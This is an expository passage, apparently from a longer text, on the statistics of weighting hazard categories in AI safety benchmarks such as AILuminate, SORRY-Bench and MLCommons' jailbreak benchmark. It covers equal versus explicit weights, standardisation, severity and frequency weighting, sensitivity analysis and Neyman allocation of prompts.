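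Choosing which categories to include is also a judgement. SORRY-Bench removed "Impersonation" because its definition was ambiguous and most models complied with such requests to some degree. If a model complied with all ten Impersonation requests and 30% of the others, removing the category would lower its overall rate from 31.6% to 30%. MLCommons left specialized advice out of the jailbreak benchmark because its standard allows full answers on these topics if they carry a disclaimer, and someone using a jailbreak will ignore disclaimers. Both reasons are sensible, but neither decision follows from a policy of equal counts.

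### How the categories are drawn

Equal counts give every category the same weight, so a topic's total weight depends on how many categories it has. AILuminate's specialized advice category covers medical, legal, financial and electoral advice. If MLCommons made each of these a category with 1,000 prompts, the benchmark would have 15 categories, and advice would have 4/15 of the weight (27%) instead of 1/12 (8%). If a system had a violation rate of 30% on each kind of advice and an average of 5% on the other eleven hazards, its overall rate would rise from 7.1% to 11.7% with no change in its behavior.

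Other category boundaries in AILuminate would be just as easy to move. Its nonviolent crimes category covers personal, financial, property, drug and weapons crimes as well as cybercrime. If these were six separate categories, together they would have 6/17 of the weight, or 35%.

Merging categories has the opposite effect. Suppose MLCommons had treated violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation as one category in its jailbreak benchmark, with six prompts from each. If those prompts were typical, the baseline rate would have been about 13.1% instead of 11.1%, because these four hazards all have below-average baseline rates. The average drop in safety under attack would have been about 6.1 points instead of 7.6.

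The OECD handbook warns that when an index groups its variables and weights them all equally, groups with more variables get more weight. SORRY-Bench has four broad domains, and the one for unqualified advice contains five of the 44 categories. A model that answered every request for such advice and refused everything else would have an overall answer rate of 11%, or 25% if the four domains counted equally.

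Other researchers have grouped the same categories differently. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on making models refuse selected kinds of request, assigns 18 of SORRY-Bench's categories to crime, eight to hate and one to health. Under this grouping, crime has 41% of the weight in SORRY-Bench's overall rate and health has 2%. The paper reports refusal rates for each group as well as for all 440 prompts, so readers don't have to rely on that weighting.

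It is hard to draw category boundaries neutrally. For SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues broke up vague categories from earlier datasets, such as "illegal activities". Four of the researchers then reviewed the old prompts that fitted nowhere and added or subdivided categories until they all agreed. This is a careful way to cover every topic that had come up before, but topics that earlier researchers had explored in detail probably ended up with more categories. If so, some of the old imbalance survives in the list of categories, even though each has ten prompts.

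Xie and colleagues used narrow categories because what counts as illegal differs between countries, and narrow categories let users choose the ones that matter to them. Narrow categories are better for that purpose, but an average over all of them still depends on how finely the researchers divided each topic.

### Equal weight and unequal influence

Each hazard in the jailbreak benchmark has a weight of 1/11, but hazards with high violation rates contribute far more to the total. Halving the baseline rate for sexual content would lower the overall rate by 20.31 / 2 / 11, or 0.92 points, while halving the rate for violent crimes would lower it by only 0.07 points. Sexual content, hate and privacy together account for 46% of all baseline violations, while violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons account for about 4%.

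This is not necessarily a fault. The systems gave only three violating answers to plain requests about violent crimes, so there was little left to improve. A percentage point still counts the same in every category. But a developer who can halve the violation rate in any one category with the same effort will get the most credit for working on sexual content, which is a hazard only in some applications.

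A hazard can also contribute a lot to the total without affecting the ranking. If every system has a rate of 80% in some category, that category raises all their scores equally. In SORRY-Bench, most of the 56 models tested readily gave legal advice, but Gemini-1.5-Flash refused every such request. The category therefore helps to distinguish Gemini-1.5-Flash from most other models, but does much less to distinguish those models from one another.

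Researchers in educational testing distinguish between a component's *nominal weight*, the number in the formula, and its *effective weight*, which depends on how much the component contributes to differences in the total. For a benchmark with category weights $w_k$ and overall rate $Y = \sum_k w_k r_k$, the effective weight is

$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(w_k r_k,\, Y)}{\operatorname{var}(Y)},$$

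where the covariance and variance are taken across the systems being compared. The effective weights add up to 1. With only two systems, $\varepsilon_k$ is simply the part of their overall difference that comes from category $k$, divided by that difference.

Models A and B, from the earlier example, differ by 5 points on the equal-category average. Weapons contributes +6 points to this gap, fraud 0 and hate −1. Each hazard has a nominal weight of one third, but the effective weights, which are shares of the gap, are 1.2 for weapons, 0 for fraud and −0.2 for hate. Hate has a negative effective weight because model A does better on hate but worse overall.

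Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, object that a negative number can't be a share of anything. They prefer to measure the average fraction by which the variation in the overall score would shrink if one component were held fixed, which is never negative. In their example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are unrelated but publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 7/9 (78%) of the variation in the overall score. By the paper's own formula, teaching and administration account for 11% each, though the example misprints this as 1.6%.

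Putting all three scores on the same scale doesn't solve the problem if some of them are correlated. In the dean's second example, the variances are equal, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. Holding either one constant would remove 66% of the variation in the total score, compared with 23% for publications, because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. A safety benchmark could have the same problem if the training that makes a model refuse one kind of crime also makes it refuse several others. Scores in those categories would be correlated, and together they would dominate the ranking.

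Paruolo and colleagues found mismatches between weight and influence in real indices. In a 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the staff-to-student ratio had 20% of the weight but only about 9% of the total influence. In most of the six indices they studied, no set of non-negative weights would have given the components their stated importance.

Safety benchmarks probably shouldn't aim for equal influence, though. The dean has to combine publications with teaching scores, which have no common unit, but violation rates are all shares of responses. Effective weights also depend on which systems are being compared. If a benchmark maker adjusted the nominal weights to make the effective weights equal, adding a new system could change the scores of all the old ones. Effective weights are more useful for checking which hazards most affect a ranking.

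Correlation with another category isn't a sufficient reason to reduce a category's weight either. The OECD handbook gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, which both measure how ready firms are for e-business. Their correlation was 0.88 in 2003, but they may still measure different things. Likewise, models that help with fraud may also tend to help with hacking, but fraud and hacking harm different people.

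### Hidden weights in relative grades

To grade a system on AILuminate, MLCommons divides its score, the overall violation rate, by that of the reference system:

$$S^* = \frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}.$$

A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 is Good, from 1.5 up to 3 is Fair, and 3 or more is Poor. Excellent requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, regardless of the reference's rate. MLCommons grades each hazard the same way, using only the prompts in that category.

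A reader might expect the overall ratio to be the plain average of the hazard ratios, since every hazard has 1,000 prompts. To see why it isn't, let $a_k$ be the system's category rates, $b_k$ the reference system's rates (all above zero) and $s_k$ the prompt shares. Multiplying and dividing each term in the numerator by $b_k$ gives

$$S^* = \frac{\sum_k s_k a_k}{\sum_j s_j b_j} = \sum_k u_k\, \frac{a_k}{b_k}, \qquad u_k = \frac{s_k b_k}{\sum_j s_j b_j}.$$

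The weight $u_k$ is the share of the reference system's violations that fall in category $k$. With equal prompt counts, a hazard gets more weight the more often the reference system fails on it. AILuminate's reference rates are about 24% for weapons and 11% for hate, so the weapons ratio would have about 2.2 times the weight of the hate ratio.

Suppose a reference system had the baseline rates in the jailbreak table, and a second system matched it on ten hazards but had ten times the reference rate on violent crimes, or 15.6%. The second system would get Poor for violent crimes but be comfortably within Good overall, with a ratio of 1.12, because violent crimes account for 1.3% of the reference system's violations. It would have to reach 40 times the reference rate on violent crimes to drop to Fair overall, whereas four times the reference rate on sexual content would be enough.

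Each of these thresholds represents an increase of about 61 percentage points in the category rate, even though they look very unequal, so the hazards still have equal weight in percentage points. Dividing all scores by the same reference score doesn't change the order of the systems. The hidden weights matter to someone who reads the hazard grades and wonders why the overall grade doesn't resemble their average.

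To set AILuminate's composite reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the higher of their two violation rates. It does this separately for the overall score and for each hazard, so that at least two such systems earn Good or better.

The average of the hazard references can therefore be higher than the overall reference. Suppose one of the two systems has rates of 10% on hate and 20% on weapons, and the other has the reverse. In a benchmark with equal numbers of prompts on these two hazards, the reference rate is 20% for each hazard but 15% overall. A new system with a rate of 29% on both would have a ratio of 1.45 for each hazard and 1.93 overall, so it would get Good on both hazards but Fair overall. This can't happen if the same reference system has the higher rate on every hazard, because the overall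 ratio is then a weighted average of the hazard ratios.

For the jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues use a single reference system, the second-best of the small systems on the plain prompts. This avoids the mismatch, but the hidden weights then depend on one small model's strengths and weaknesses, and will shift when MLCommons replaces that model. If the new reference is much safer on weapons and equally safe on other hazards, a smaller share of its violations will concern weapons, so a system's weapons ratio will count for less in its overall ratio.

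Relative grading still has advantages. MLCommons wants grades to reflect what good, widely available systems can currently achieve, and expects the standard to rise as those systems improve. Ghosh and colleagues add that the judge's false alarms also affect the reference system, which reduces their effect on the grades.

### What sets the rate in each category

Equal counts determine the weights but not the rates. These depend partly on which prompts the benchmark makers choose.

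The jailbreak benchmark kept only prompts that at least two of twelve systems had failed, and favoured those that most had handled safely. This screening tends to make hazards look more alike. Suppose a typical privacy prompt draws unsafe responses from six of the twelve systems and a typical weapons prompt from none. The screening removes the typical weapons prompts and favours the privacy prompts that most systems handle safely. Each remaining prompt, for either hazard, might then have drawn two or three unsafe responses. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts aren't a random sample of each hazard. The 11.08% is therefore an equal-weight average over this selection, and a random selection from the same practice set could give a very different figure.

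The rules for what counts as a violation also differ between hazards. The standard behind the jailbreak benchmark has two scales from 0 to 2. One measures whether a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other how much practical help it gives. For nine of the eleven hazards, a score of 2 on either scale is a violation. For privacy and sexual content, only the second scale applies. The standard is stricter about child sexual exploitation, with no exception for fiction and no assumption that the user means well.

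In AILuminate version 1.0, the disclaimer rule for specialized advice is unusually easy to satisfy, because annotators don't check whether the advice is correct. If a chatbot had a violation rate of 30% in this category, its developer could lower the chatbot's overall rate by up to 2.5 points by adding a standard warning to every answer. Eliminating a 30% violation rate on weapons would also lower the overall rate by 2.5 points.

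SORRY-Bench's scoring rule has a similar effect on its reworded prompts. Xie and colleagues rewrote all 440 prompts in 20 ways, including slang, persuasion, translation and four kinds of encoding, so each rewording has the same number of prompts. They count a response as a refusal unless it gives substantial help, so nonsense counts as a refusal. On the plain prompts, Mistral-7B, a small open model, complied with 67% of requests and GPT-4o with 30%. Mistral-7B complied with almost none of the encoded requests, evidently because it couldn't read them. Averaged over the 16 other rewordings, GPT-4o's compliance rate is about 14 points lower than Mistral-7B's. With the four encodings included at equal weight, the gap shrinks to about 6 points.

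## Choosing weights openly: severity, frequency and expert judgement

Equal weights make a missing disclaimer count as much as help with a nerve agent. A benchmark maker who finds that unacceptable can instead use *explicit weights*, which are stated in advance with reasons. The reasons are usually how severe each hazard is, how often it comes up in use, or what experts think a safe system must get right.

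### One fixed mix for every system

A *standardised rate* averages a system's category rates with one fixed set of explicit weights, the same for every system compared:

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

The pooled rate has the same form, but its weights come from the prompt counts, so they can differ between systems. System A is safer than System B in both categories, and any standardised rate would rank them in the same order.

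Epidemiologists call this direct standardisation. The method multiplies the death rate in each age group by that group's share of a fixed "standard population" and adds up the results. *Age Standardization of Death Rates* (Anderson and Rosenberg, 1998) dates the first age-adjusted death rates to 1841 and gives an example that compares two groups. One has a lower death rate than the other at every age, but its overall rate is higher, at 50 per 1,000 against 40, because 60% of its members are 65 or over, compared with 10% in the other group. With a standard population in which 40% are 65 or over, the older group's adjusted rate is 42 per 1,000 and the younger group's is 52.

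Somebody has to choose the standard population, and the choice can change whether a death rate appears to rise or fall. American health statisticians had used the 1940 population since 1943. Starting with the 1999 data, they switched to the projected population for 2000, which raised the weight on people aged 65 and over from 6.8% to 12.6%. Between 1979 and 1995, the cancer death rate fell by 0.7% on the old standard but rose by 3.8% on the new one. The results differ because the rate fell by a third among people under 25 and by a fifth among those aged 25 to 64, but rose by 15% among older people.

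The new standard also changed a comparison between groups. The death rate for black Americans in 1995 was 60% higher than for white Americans on the 1940 standard, but 40% higher on the 2000 standard. The gap narrowed because the 2000 standard gives more weight to people over 65, among whom the difference was only about 10%. Among people under 25, black Americans died at twice the rate of white Americans.

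For most leading causes of death, the two standards gave nearly the same trend because the rates at different ages had moved together. This fits the earlier result that changing the common weights can reverse a comparison only when it goes one way in some categories and the other way in others.

Anderson and Rosenberg concede that no standard population is the correct one, and they warn that an age-adjusted rate means little on its own. The same American deaths in 1995 gave an age-adjusted rate of 504 per 100,000 on the old standard and 919 on the new. Rates can be compared only if they use the same standard, as Hoyert and Anderson repeated when the first data on the new standard came out. A benchmark that changes its weights should likewise recalculate its old scores.

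### Weighting by severity

The best argument for severity weights is that a total people use to make decisions should worsen more when a system starts helping with more serious harms. This is hard to resist in extreme cases, such as a missing disclaimer compared with help making a nerve agent.

People who agree on the order of the categories can still disagree on the weights. Weights of 3 and 1 imply that one violating response in the first category is as bad as three in the second. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks in their review distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels from earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

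The review recommends that benchmark makers say whether the steps on their scale are equal. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, the same researchers used a clinical scale from 0 to 3 and asked experts how much each level should count. The resulting weights were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so level 3 counts ten times as much as level 1. With the scale's own numbers as weights, it would count three times as much.

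People also disagree about which level an item belongs to. A master's thesis, He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested a system that answers questions about British building rules. Each of the 150 test questions had a weight of 3 if it bore on life safety, 2 for compliance or property and 1 for general matters. A second, blind rating gave the same weight to only 91 questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.226. Building safety is a technical field with written rules, so raters may well agree less about hate or defamation.

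Severity can also vary a lot within a category. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) scores each of its 3,801 prompts, which pair an image with text, instead of scoring each category. A score of 0 means no harm, 1 to 3 minor and reversible harm, 4 to 6 irreversible but not lethal harm, and 7 to 10 death or catastrophe. GPT-4o scored the plainly worded versions of each request, and disguised versions inherited the score, on the reasoning that disguising a request doesn't change the harm it aims at. The mean score was 5.08.

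These scores have written definitions, but a language model assigns them, and they rate the intent behind a prompt. A response can be harmful even if it gives the user little of what the prompt asked for.

Shi and colleagues report an Average Harm Severity that covers only a model's harmful responses, so it can rise even when the model improves. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful responses to 1,000 prompts, half with a severity of 2 and half with 8. The average is 5. If its developer then eliminates 40 of the milder ones, the average rises to 7. Multiplying the average by the share of responses that are harmful gives the mean severity per prompt, with harmless responses counted as zero. In this example, that mean falls from 0.50 to 0.42. Readers can calculate it themselves because the benchmark also publishes each model's harmful rate.

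### Weighting by frequency

A company that runs a chatbot may want to know how often its users will get a violating answer. If category $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of all requests, and real requests are as hard to handle safely as the benchmark's prompts, that rate is $\sum_k q_k r_k$. The main attraction of this approach is that the weights describe actual use and so could be measured.

Prompt counts are sometimes already the right weights. Suppose an auditor draws 5,000 requests at random from the chatbot's logs and reports the share that got violating answers. Each category's share of the prompts estimates its $q_k$, so the pooled rate estimates the figure the company wanted to know. Averaging the categories equally would give a worse estimate.

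This works only if the prompts are a random sample of the relevant traffic and the goal is to measure frequency. If the auditor removes duplicates, a routine cleaning step, a request that a thousand people sent counts once. Capping the large categories, as *You Shouldn't Have Asked* did with its prompts from real conversations, also stops prompt counts from reflecting frequency. A sample from a coding assistant would be wrong for judging a companion app. A sample of harmful requests gives a rate among harmful requests, which is much higher than the rate among all requests.

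Most benchmarks aren't samples of traffic, so anyone who wants frequency weights has to get them from another source. Yu and colleagues tried this in their review of 210 benchmarks. They had divided the benchmarks among themselves and recorded which risks each one covers, how it quantifies them and how it connects its scores to the world. A second researcher checked each entry. They found that 170 benchmarks test only for known risks with predefined triggers, 186 use a fixed set of data, and 143 rely on single exchanges. Yu and colleagues treat these counts as rough trends because they depend on manual coding.

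One of its ten recommendations is to adjust benchmark rates for how often each hazard comes up in use. To illustrate, the researchers took the refusal rates of 20 models on four categories of AIR 2024 from a public leaderboard. They took the frequency of each category from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot exchanges, and calculated

$$\text{estimated frequency of failure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}.$$

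The table applies this to GPT-4o.

| Category | Prevalence in WildChat | Not refused by GPT-4o | Estimated failures per 10,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 18.9% | 0.9 |
| Hate | 0.14% | 31.8% | 4.5 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 50.0% | 296.5 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 51.1% | 40.4 |
| All four | 6.91% | | 342.3 |

GPT-4o fails at about the same rate on sexual content and violence, but its estimated number of failures is seven times higher for sexual content because people ask about it much more.

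The adjustment had much less effect on which models look safest. If we add up the four categories for each model and compare the totals with a plain mean, only ten of the 190 model pairs change order. Claude 3 Sonnet is first either way. Claude 3 Opus drops from third to fifth, behind Llama 3 8B and, narrowly, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Yu and colleagues present this as an illustration and note that WildChat is not a representative sample. They also note that the adjustment ignores severity, since twice as many failures on extremism could do far more than twice the harm. The multiplication also assumes that models fail on real requests as often as on AIR 2024's prompts. That is especially doubtful for sexual content, because many real requests are probably for fiction that a provider might reasonably allow.

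The main objection to frequency weights is that they give rare disasters almost no effect on a model's total. A model that complied with every request about self-harm would add at most five failures per 10,000 exchanges, which it could offset by refusing slightly more requests for erotica. The weight for weapons of mass destruction would presumably be even smaller.

### Expected harm and exam blueprints

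Multiplying frequency by severity addresses both complaints in principle. If one violating response in category $k$ does harm $c_k$, the total expected harm is proportional to $\sum_k q_k c_k r_k$, so the weights should be proportional to $q_k c_k$. Safety engineers have long treated risk as likelihood times severity.

Readers can use the product to work out what severity judgements a ranking requires. Frequency weights put Llama 3 8B ahead of Claude 3 Opus because of sexual content. If failures on self-harm, hate and violence are equally bad, each would have to be more than 15 times as bad as a failure on sexual content for Opus to have the lower expected harm. This gives people who disagree about the ranking a specific ratio to argue about.

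Estimates of severity and frequency are both uncertain, and their errors multiply. Yu and colleagues estimated, for example, the yearly cost of copyright violations for a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries. They multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on HarmBench's copyright prompts under attack (0.6%) by the share of such attacks in real use (about 1%), the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical court award of $31,591, which gives a cost on the order of $10,000 a year.

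They call the estimate an order-of-magnitude illustration, and several inputs are stand-ins. Nobody knows what share of real jailbreaks concern copyright, so they used the share of all queries that look like jailbreaks. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which understates the expected loss because a few awards are enormous. If the awards followed a log-normal distribution with the reported spread, the ordinary mean and the final estimate would both be about 13 times higher.

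Expected harm can also depend on factors unrelated to a model's behaviour, such as market share. For suicide attempts, the teenage mental-health benchmark put the potential-harm burden of gpt-5.6-sol at about 14 times that of claude-sonnet-5. The calculation includes each company's share of users, 59% and 3% respectively, a ratio of about 20. The estimate per conversation is therefore lower for gpt-5.6-sol. The total helps decide where to intervene first, but a buyer comparing the models should exclude market share.

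People who design professional licensing exams have faced a similar problem, such as deciding how many questions to ask doctors about colds and how many about heart attacks. In 1989 the testing researcher Michael Kane and three colleagues proposed a multiplicative model, in which a task's importance depends on its frequency times its criticality. Exam boards still collect both kinds of evidence. NCSBN's *The Life Cycle of the NCLEX Test Plan* describes how the organisation reviews the plans for the American nursing exams every three years, using surveys that ask thousands of newly licensed nurses how often they perform each task and how important it is.

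O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues checked the exam for family doctors in *Validating the Test Plan Specifications for the American Board of Family Medicine's Certification Examination*. They took the frequency of diagnoses from a national survey of medical visits and asked a panel of experts how critical it was to diagnose and treat each condition correctly.

The resulting plan, or blueprint, sets the share of questions on each topic, so a plain percentage of correct answers weights the topics as intended. Safety benchmarks could also set their prompt counts from a blueprint. Unequal counts would then be deliberate, and the pooled rate would be a standardised rate.

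A blueprint is useful because a named group follows a known procedure and revises the result on a schedule, but it relies on experts having relevant experience. Nurses know which tasks they do every day, whereas hardly anyone has seen a chatbot help with a chemical attack. The choice of panel also matters. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which demographic groups differed systematically in how they rated the same model responses, with men rating them as less toxic than women did.

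### A three-to-one weighting

MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark covers eleven hazards. Suppose a reviewer considers violations on the five physical hazards (violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons) three times as serious as those on the other six. The weights add up to 5 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 21, so each physical hazard gets 3/21 of the weight and each of the others gets 1/21. This raises the physical hazards' combined share from 45% to 71%.

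On the plain prompts, the category rates that Maple and colleagues published add up to 31.77 for the physical hazards and 90.10 for the others. The weighted baseline is therefore

$$\frac{3 \times 31.77 + 90.10}{21} = 8.83\%,$$

compared with 11.08% under equal weights. The same calculation lowers the rate under attack from 18.65% to 17.60%. The gap between them, which measures how much safety the attacks cost, rises from 7.57 to 8.77 points.

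Giving physical hazards more weight makes the systems look safer on both kinds of prompt, even though it sounds stricter, because they do better on those hazards than on the rest. It also makes them look more vulnerable to jailbreaks, because attacks raise the violation rate by an average of 10.1 points on physical hazards and 5.5 points on the others. Since the violation rate depends on the weights, the difference between 11.08% and 8.83% doesn't show that the systems improved.

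The choice of 3 is open to dispute, so the next table varies it.

| Weight of a physical hazard relative to another | Baseline | Under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 9.60% | 17.96% | 8.36 |
| 3 | 8.83% | 17.60% | 8.77 |
| 5 | 8.03% | 17.23% | 9.20 |
| Physical hazards only | 6.35% | 16.44% | 10.09 |

A reader who thinks physical hazards deserve anywhere from equal weight to five times as much can conclude that the attacks lower the safety score by 7.6 to 9.2 points. Within that range, the choice of weight changes the estimate by at most 1.6 points.

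### When weights hardly matter

A short derivation shows what determines the size of the change. Let $w_k$ be the raw weights, such as 3 and 1, with mean $\bar{w}$. Let $M$ be the plain mean of the $K$ category rates and $R_w$ their weighted mean. The covariance of weights and rates is

$$\operatorname{cov}(w, r) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (w_k - \bar{w})(r_k - M) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k w_k r_k - \bar{w}M.$$

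Since the weights add up to $K\bar{w}$, the first term on the right is $\bar{w}R_w$. Dividing by $\bar{w}$ gives

$$R_w - M = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(w, r)}{\bar{w}} = \rho \cdot \frac{\sigma_w}{\bar{w}} \cdot \sigma_r,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between weights and rates, and $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_r$ are their standard deviations.

Weighting therefore hardly changes the total if the weights or the rates are nearly equal across categories, or if the heavier categories don't have systematically higher or lower rates. The earlier formula for the gap between the pooled rate and the equal-category average is the special case in which the weights are prompt counts.

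For the three-to-one weighting, the mean weight is 21/11, or 1.91. The covariance between the weights and the baseline rates is −4.30, and dividing it by the mean weight gives the drop of 2.25 points. Under attack, the drop is only 1.05 points, although the correlation between weights and rates is slightly stronger. This is because the attacks reduce the standard deviation of the category rates from 6.0 points to 2.4, and reweighting changes the average less when the rates are closer together.

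The derivation also works for single questions, with a rate of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the building-rules thesis, weights of 3, 2 and 1 made almost no difference, raising the error rate by an average of half a percentage point across 97 runs.

The change was small largely because the weights varied little. Of the 150 questions, 93 had a weight of 3 and only seven had a weight of 1, so the mean was 2.57 and the standard deviation was 23% of the mean. Even if every error had fallen on a life-safety question, the weighted rate could have been at most 3/2.57, or 1.17, times the plain one. The small change is weak evidence that severity weights are unimportant in general, because a scale that counted weapons a hundred times as much as disclaimers could change a total a great deal.

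Reweighting can also change how systems compare, even when the average stays nearly the same. Its effect on a comparison between two systems depends on the covariance between the weights and $d_k$, the difference between the systems' rates in category $k$.

### Are explicit weights arbitrary?

Equal weights and prompt counts fix how much one hazard counts relative to another, just as explicit weights do. The usual objection to explicit weights is that nobody can say why one hazard should count three times as much as another, rather than twice or five times. That is true, but critics can at least see a published weight of 3 and dispute it.

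The better answer is to find out whether the conclusion depends on the disputed number. Benchmark makers can state a range for each weight that reasonable people might accept, then check every weighting in it. For a comparison of two systems this takes only two calculations. Suppose the raw weight on category $k$ can be anything from $l_k$ to $h_k$, and $d_k$ is system A's rate minus system B's. The weighting least favourable to A uses the highest weight wherever A is worse and the lowest wherever it is better. System A is therefore safer under every weighting in the range if

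$$\sum_{d_k > 0} h_k d_k + \sum_{d_k < 0} l_k d_k < 0.$$

Swapping $h_k$ and $l_k$ gives the weighting most favourable to A. If the sum is still positive, B is safer for every weighting in the range; otherwise, the order depends on the weights.

In the earlier example, model B is 3 points worse than model A on hate and 18 points better on weapons. Suppose everyone agrees that weapons should count between one and ten times as much as hate, and that fraud should count the same as hate. Model B then leads by 5.0 to 14.8 points, so people can agree that it is safer even if they disagree about the exact weight for weapons.

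The ranking of Claude 3 Opus above Llama 3 8B fails the same test. Opus is better by 7.8 points on self-harm, 8.8 on hate and 3.5 on violence, a total of 20.1 points, but worse by 11.4 on sexual content. Opus stays ahead under every weighting only if no category can count more than 1.76 times as much as another (20.1 / 11.4). If the stated range lets one category count twice as much as another, the evaluator should report that the order depends on the weights.

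Analysts can abuse sensitivity analysis by testing only a narrow range of weights, which makes any ranking look solid. The range should therefore come from the sources of the weights, such as the spread of expert ratings or the difference between two frequency estimates.

A more serious risk is that someone chooses the weights after seeing the results. When each of two models does better than the other on some hazard, a developer who knows the category rates can work out which weights favour its own model. A company whose model is weak on hate could publish a severity scale that emphasises physical harm and give respectable reasons for it, and readers could not tell that it had tried four other scales first. A developer could even use the three-to-one weighting this way, since it lowers the baseline by a fifth.

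Publishing the weights before testing any system removes most of the opportunity to adjust them to suit the results. Basing them on an existing classification, as the three-to-one example does with MLCommons' list of physical hazards, also helps because it leaves fewer choices to adjust. If benchmark makers have to change the weights later, they can recalculate the whole series on the new standard and show the old and new results side by side, as was done with the American death statistics.

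## What reweighting costs in precision and how to allocate prompts

An evaluator can apply any weights to the category rates after a test, but some weightings make the total much noisier. Model A's weapons rate of 20% comes from ten violations in 50 responses, and another 50 prompts of the same kind could easily have produced seven or thirteen. A difference of three violations changes the pooled rate by only 0.3 points, because weapons has 5% of the weight, but it changes the equal-category average by 2 points.

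### The standard error of a weighted rate

The usual measure of this noise is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would approach with unlimited prompts of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied it to language-model tests by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger supply of possible questions. If category $k$ has an underlying violation rate $p_k$ and the responses are independent, the variance of a weighted total $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$ is

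$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \sum_k w_k^2 \, \frac{p_k (1 - p_k)}{n_k},$$

and the standard error is its square root. The weights are squared, so doubling a category's weight quadruples its contribution to the variance. The table applies the formula to model A, using the observed rates for $p_k$.

| Hazard category | Prompts | Standard error of category rate (points) | Share of variance, pooled rate | Share of variance, equal-category average |
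|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 700 | 0.53 | 43.8% | 0.8% |
| Fraud | 250 | 1.24 | 30.7% | 4.5% |
| Weapons | 50 | 5.66 | 25.5% | 94.6% |
| Standard error of total (points) | | | 0.56 | 1.94 |

The equal-category average has a standard error about three and a half times that of the pooled rate, and nearly all of its noise comes from the 50 weapons prompts. Rough 95% intervals (±1.96 standard errors) are 2.3% to 4.5% for the pooled rate and 4.9% to 12.5% for the equal-category average.

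A noisier total can still separate two models better. Model A leads model B by 1.2 points on the pooled rate, with a standard error of about 0.9 points for the difference. Model B leads by 5.0 points on the equal-category average, with a standard error of about 2.1. Only model B's lead is larger than chance would usually produce. These standard errors treat the two models' responses as independent. When models answer the same prompts, Miller recommends comparing them prompt by prompt, which usually reduces the standard error because models tend to do poorly on the same prompts.

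### Choosing counts for precision

In a pooled rate, a category's prompt count determines both how precisely the benchmark measures it and how much weight it gets. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, drew 200 prompts per type of attack from a larger dataset, sampling each harm category in proportion to its size, which preserves the dataset's implicit weights. A designer who will apply explicit weights afterwards can choose the counts for precision alone.

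The best counts are those at which one more prompt would reduce the variance equally in every category. An extra prompt in category $k$ reduces it by about $w_k^2 p_k(1-p_k)/n_k^2$. Setting these reductions equal gives

$$n_k \propto w_k \sqrt{p_k (1 - p_k)}.$$

This is called Neyman allocation. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) showed that a survey should sample each group in proportion to its size times the spread of the measured quantity within the group, not size alone. An institute in Warsaw had adjusted its sample this way for a survey of Polish workers, whose numbers varied by district. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe a bitter dispute over who first derived some basic results in sampling theory, but they credit Neyman's paper with a pivotal role in turning the mathematics into practical survey plans.

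For a benchmark, the explicit weight replaces the group's size, and $\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$ is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome. The next table compares three ways to divide 1,000 prompts to estimate model A's equal-category average.

| Allocation | Hate | Fraud | Weapons | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 250 | 50 | 1.94 |
| Even | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.85 |
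| Neyman | 190 | 266 | 543 | 0.78 |

Most of the gain comes from dropping the original counts. Fewer than 200 prompts, split evenly, would measure this average as precisely as the original 1,000. Switching from even counts to Neyman's saves another 17% of the prompts for the same precision.

Unequal counts can therefore be good design if the evaluator applies the weights afterwards. With Neyman's counts, model A's pooled rate would be about 12.3%, because more than half of the prompts would be about weapons. The equal-category average would still estimate the same 8.7%.

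Prompts may also differ in cost. Neyman allocation, as defined by GUS, Poland's statistical office, accounts for this by dividing each group's count by the square root of its cost per unit. If weapons prompts need a chemist and cost four times as much as the others, the ratio of weapons prompts to other prompts halves, and weapons gets about as many prompts as fraud.

### What a wrong guess costs

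Using Neyman's rule requires knowing the violation rates, which the test is meant to measure. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can give a larger variance than sampling in proportion to size, and said the best general advice was to sample proportionally.

A benchmark also has to work for many models with different rates. Model B is weak on hate and strong on weapons. The standard error of its equal-category average would be 0.69 points with the counts best for model A and 0.59 with even counts. Using the counts best for model B instead of even counts would lower the error only to 0.58.

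*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) supports the cautious choice by showing that prompt counts proportional to the weights minimise an error bound that doesn't depend on the rates. With equal weights, this means equal counts.

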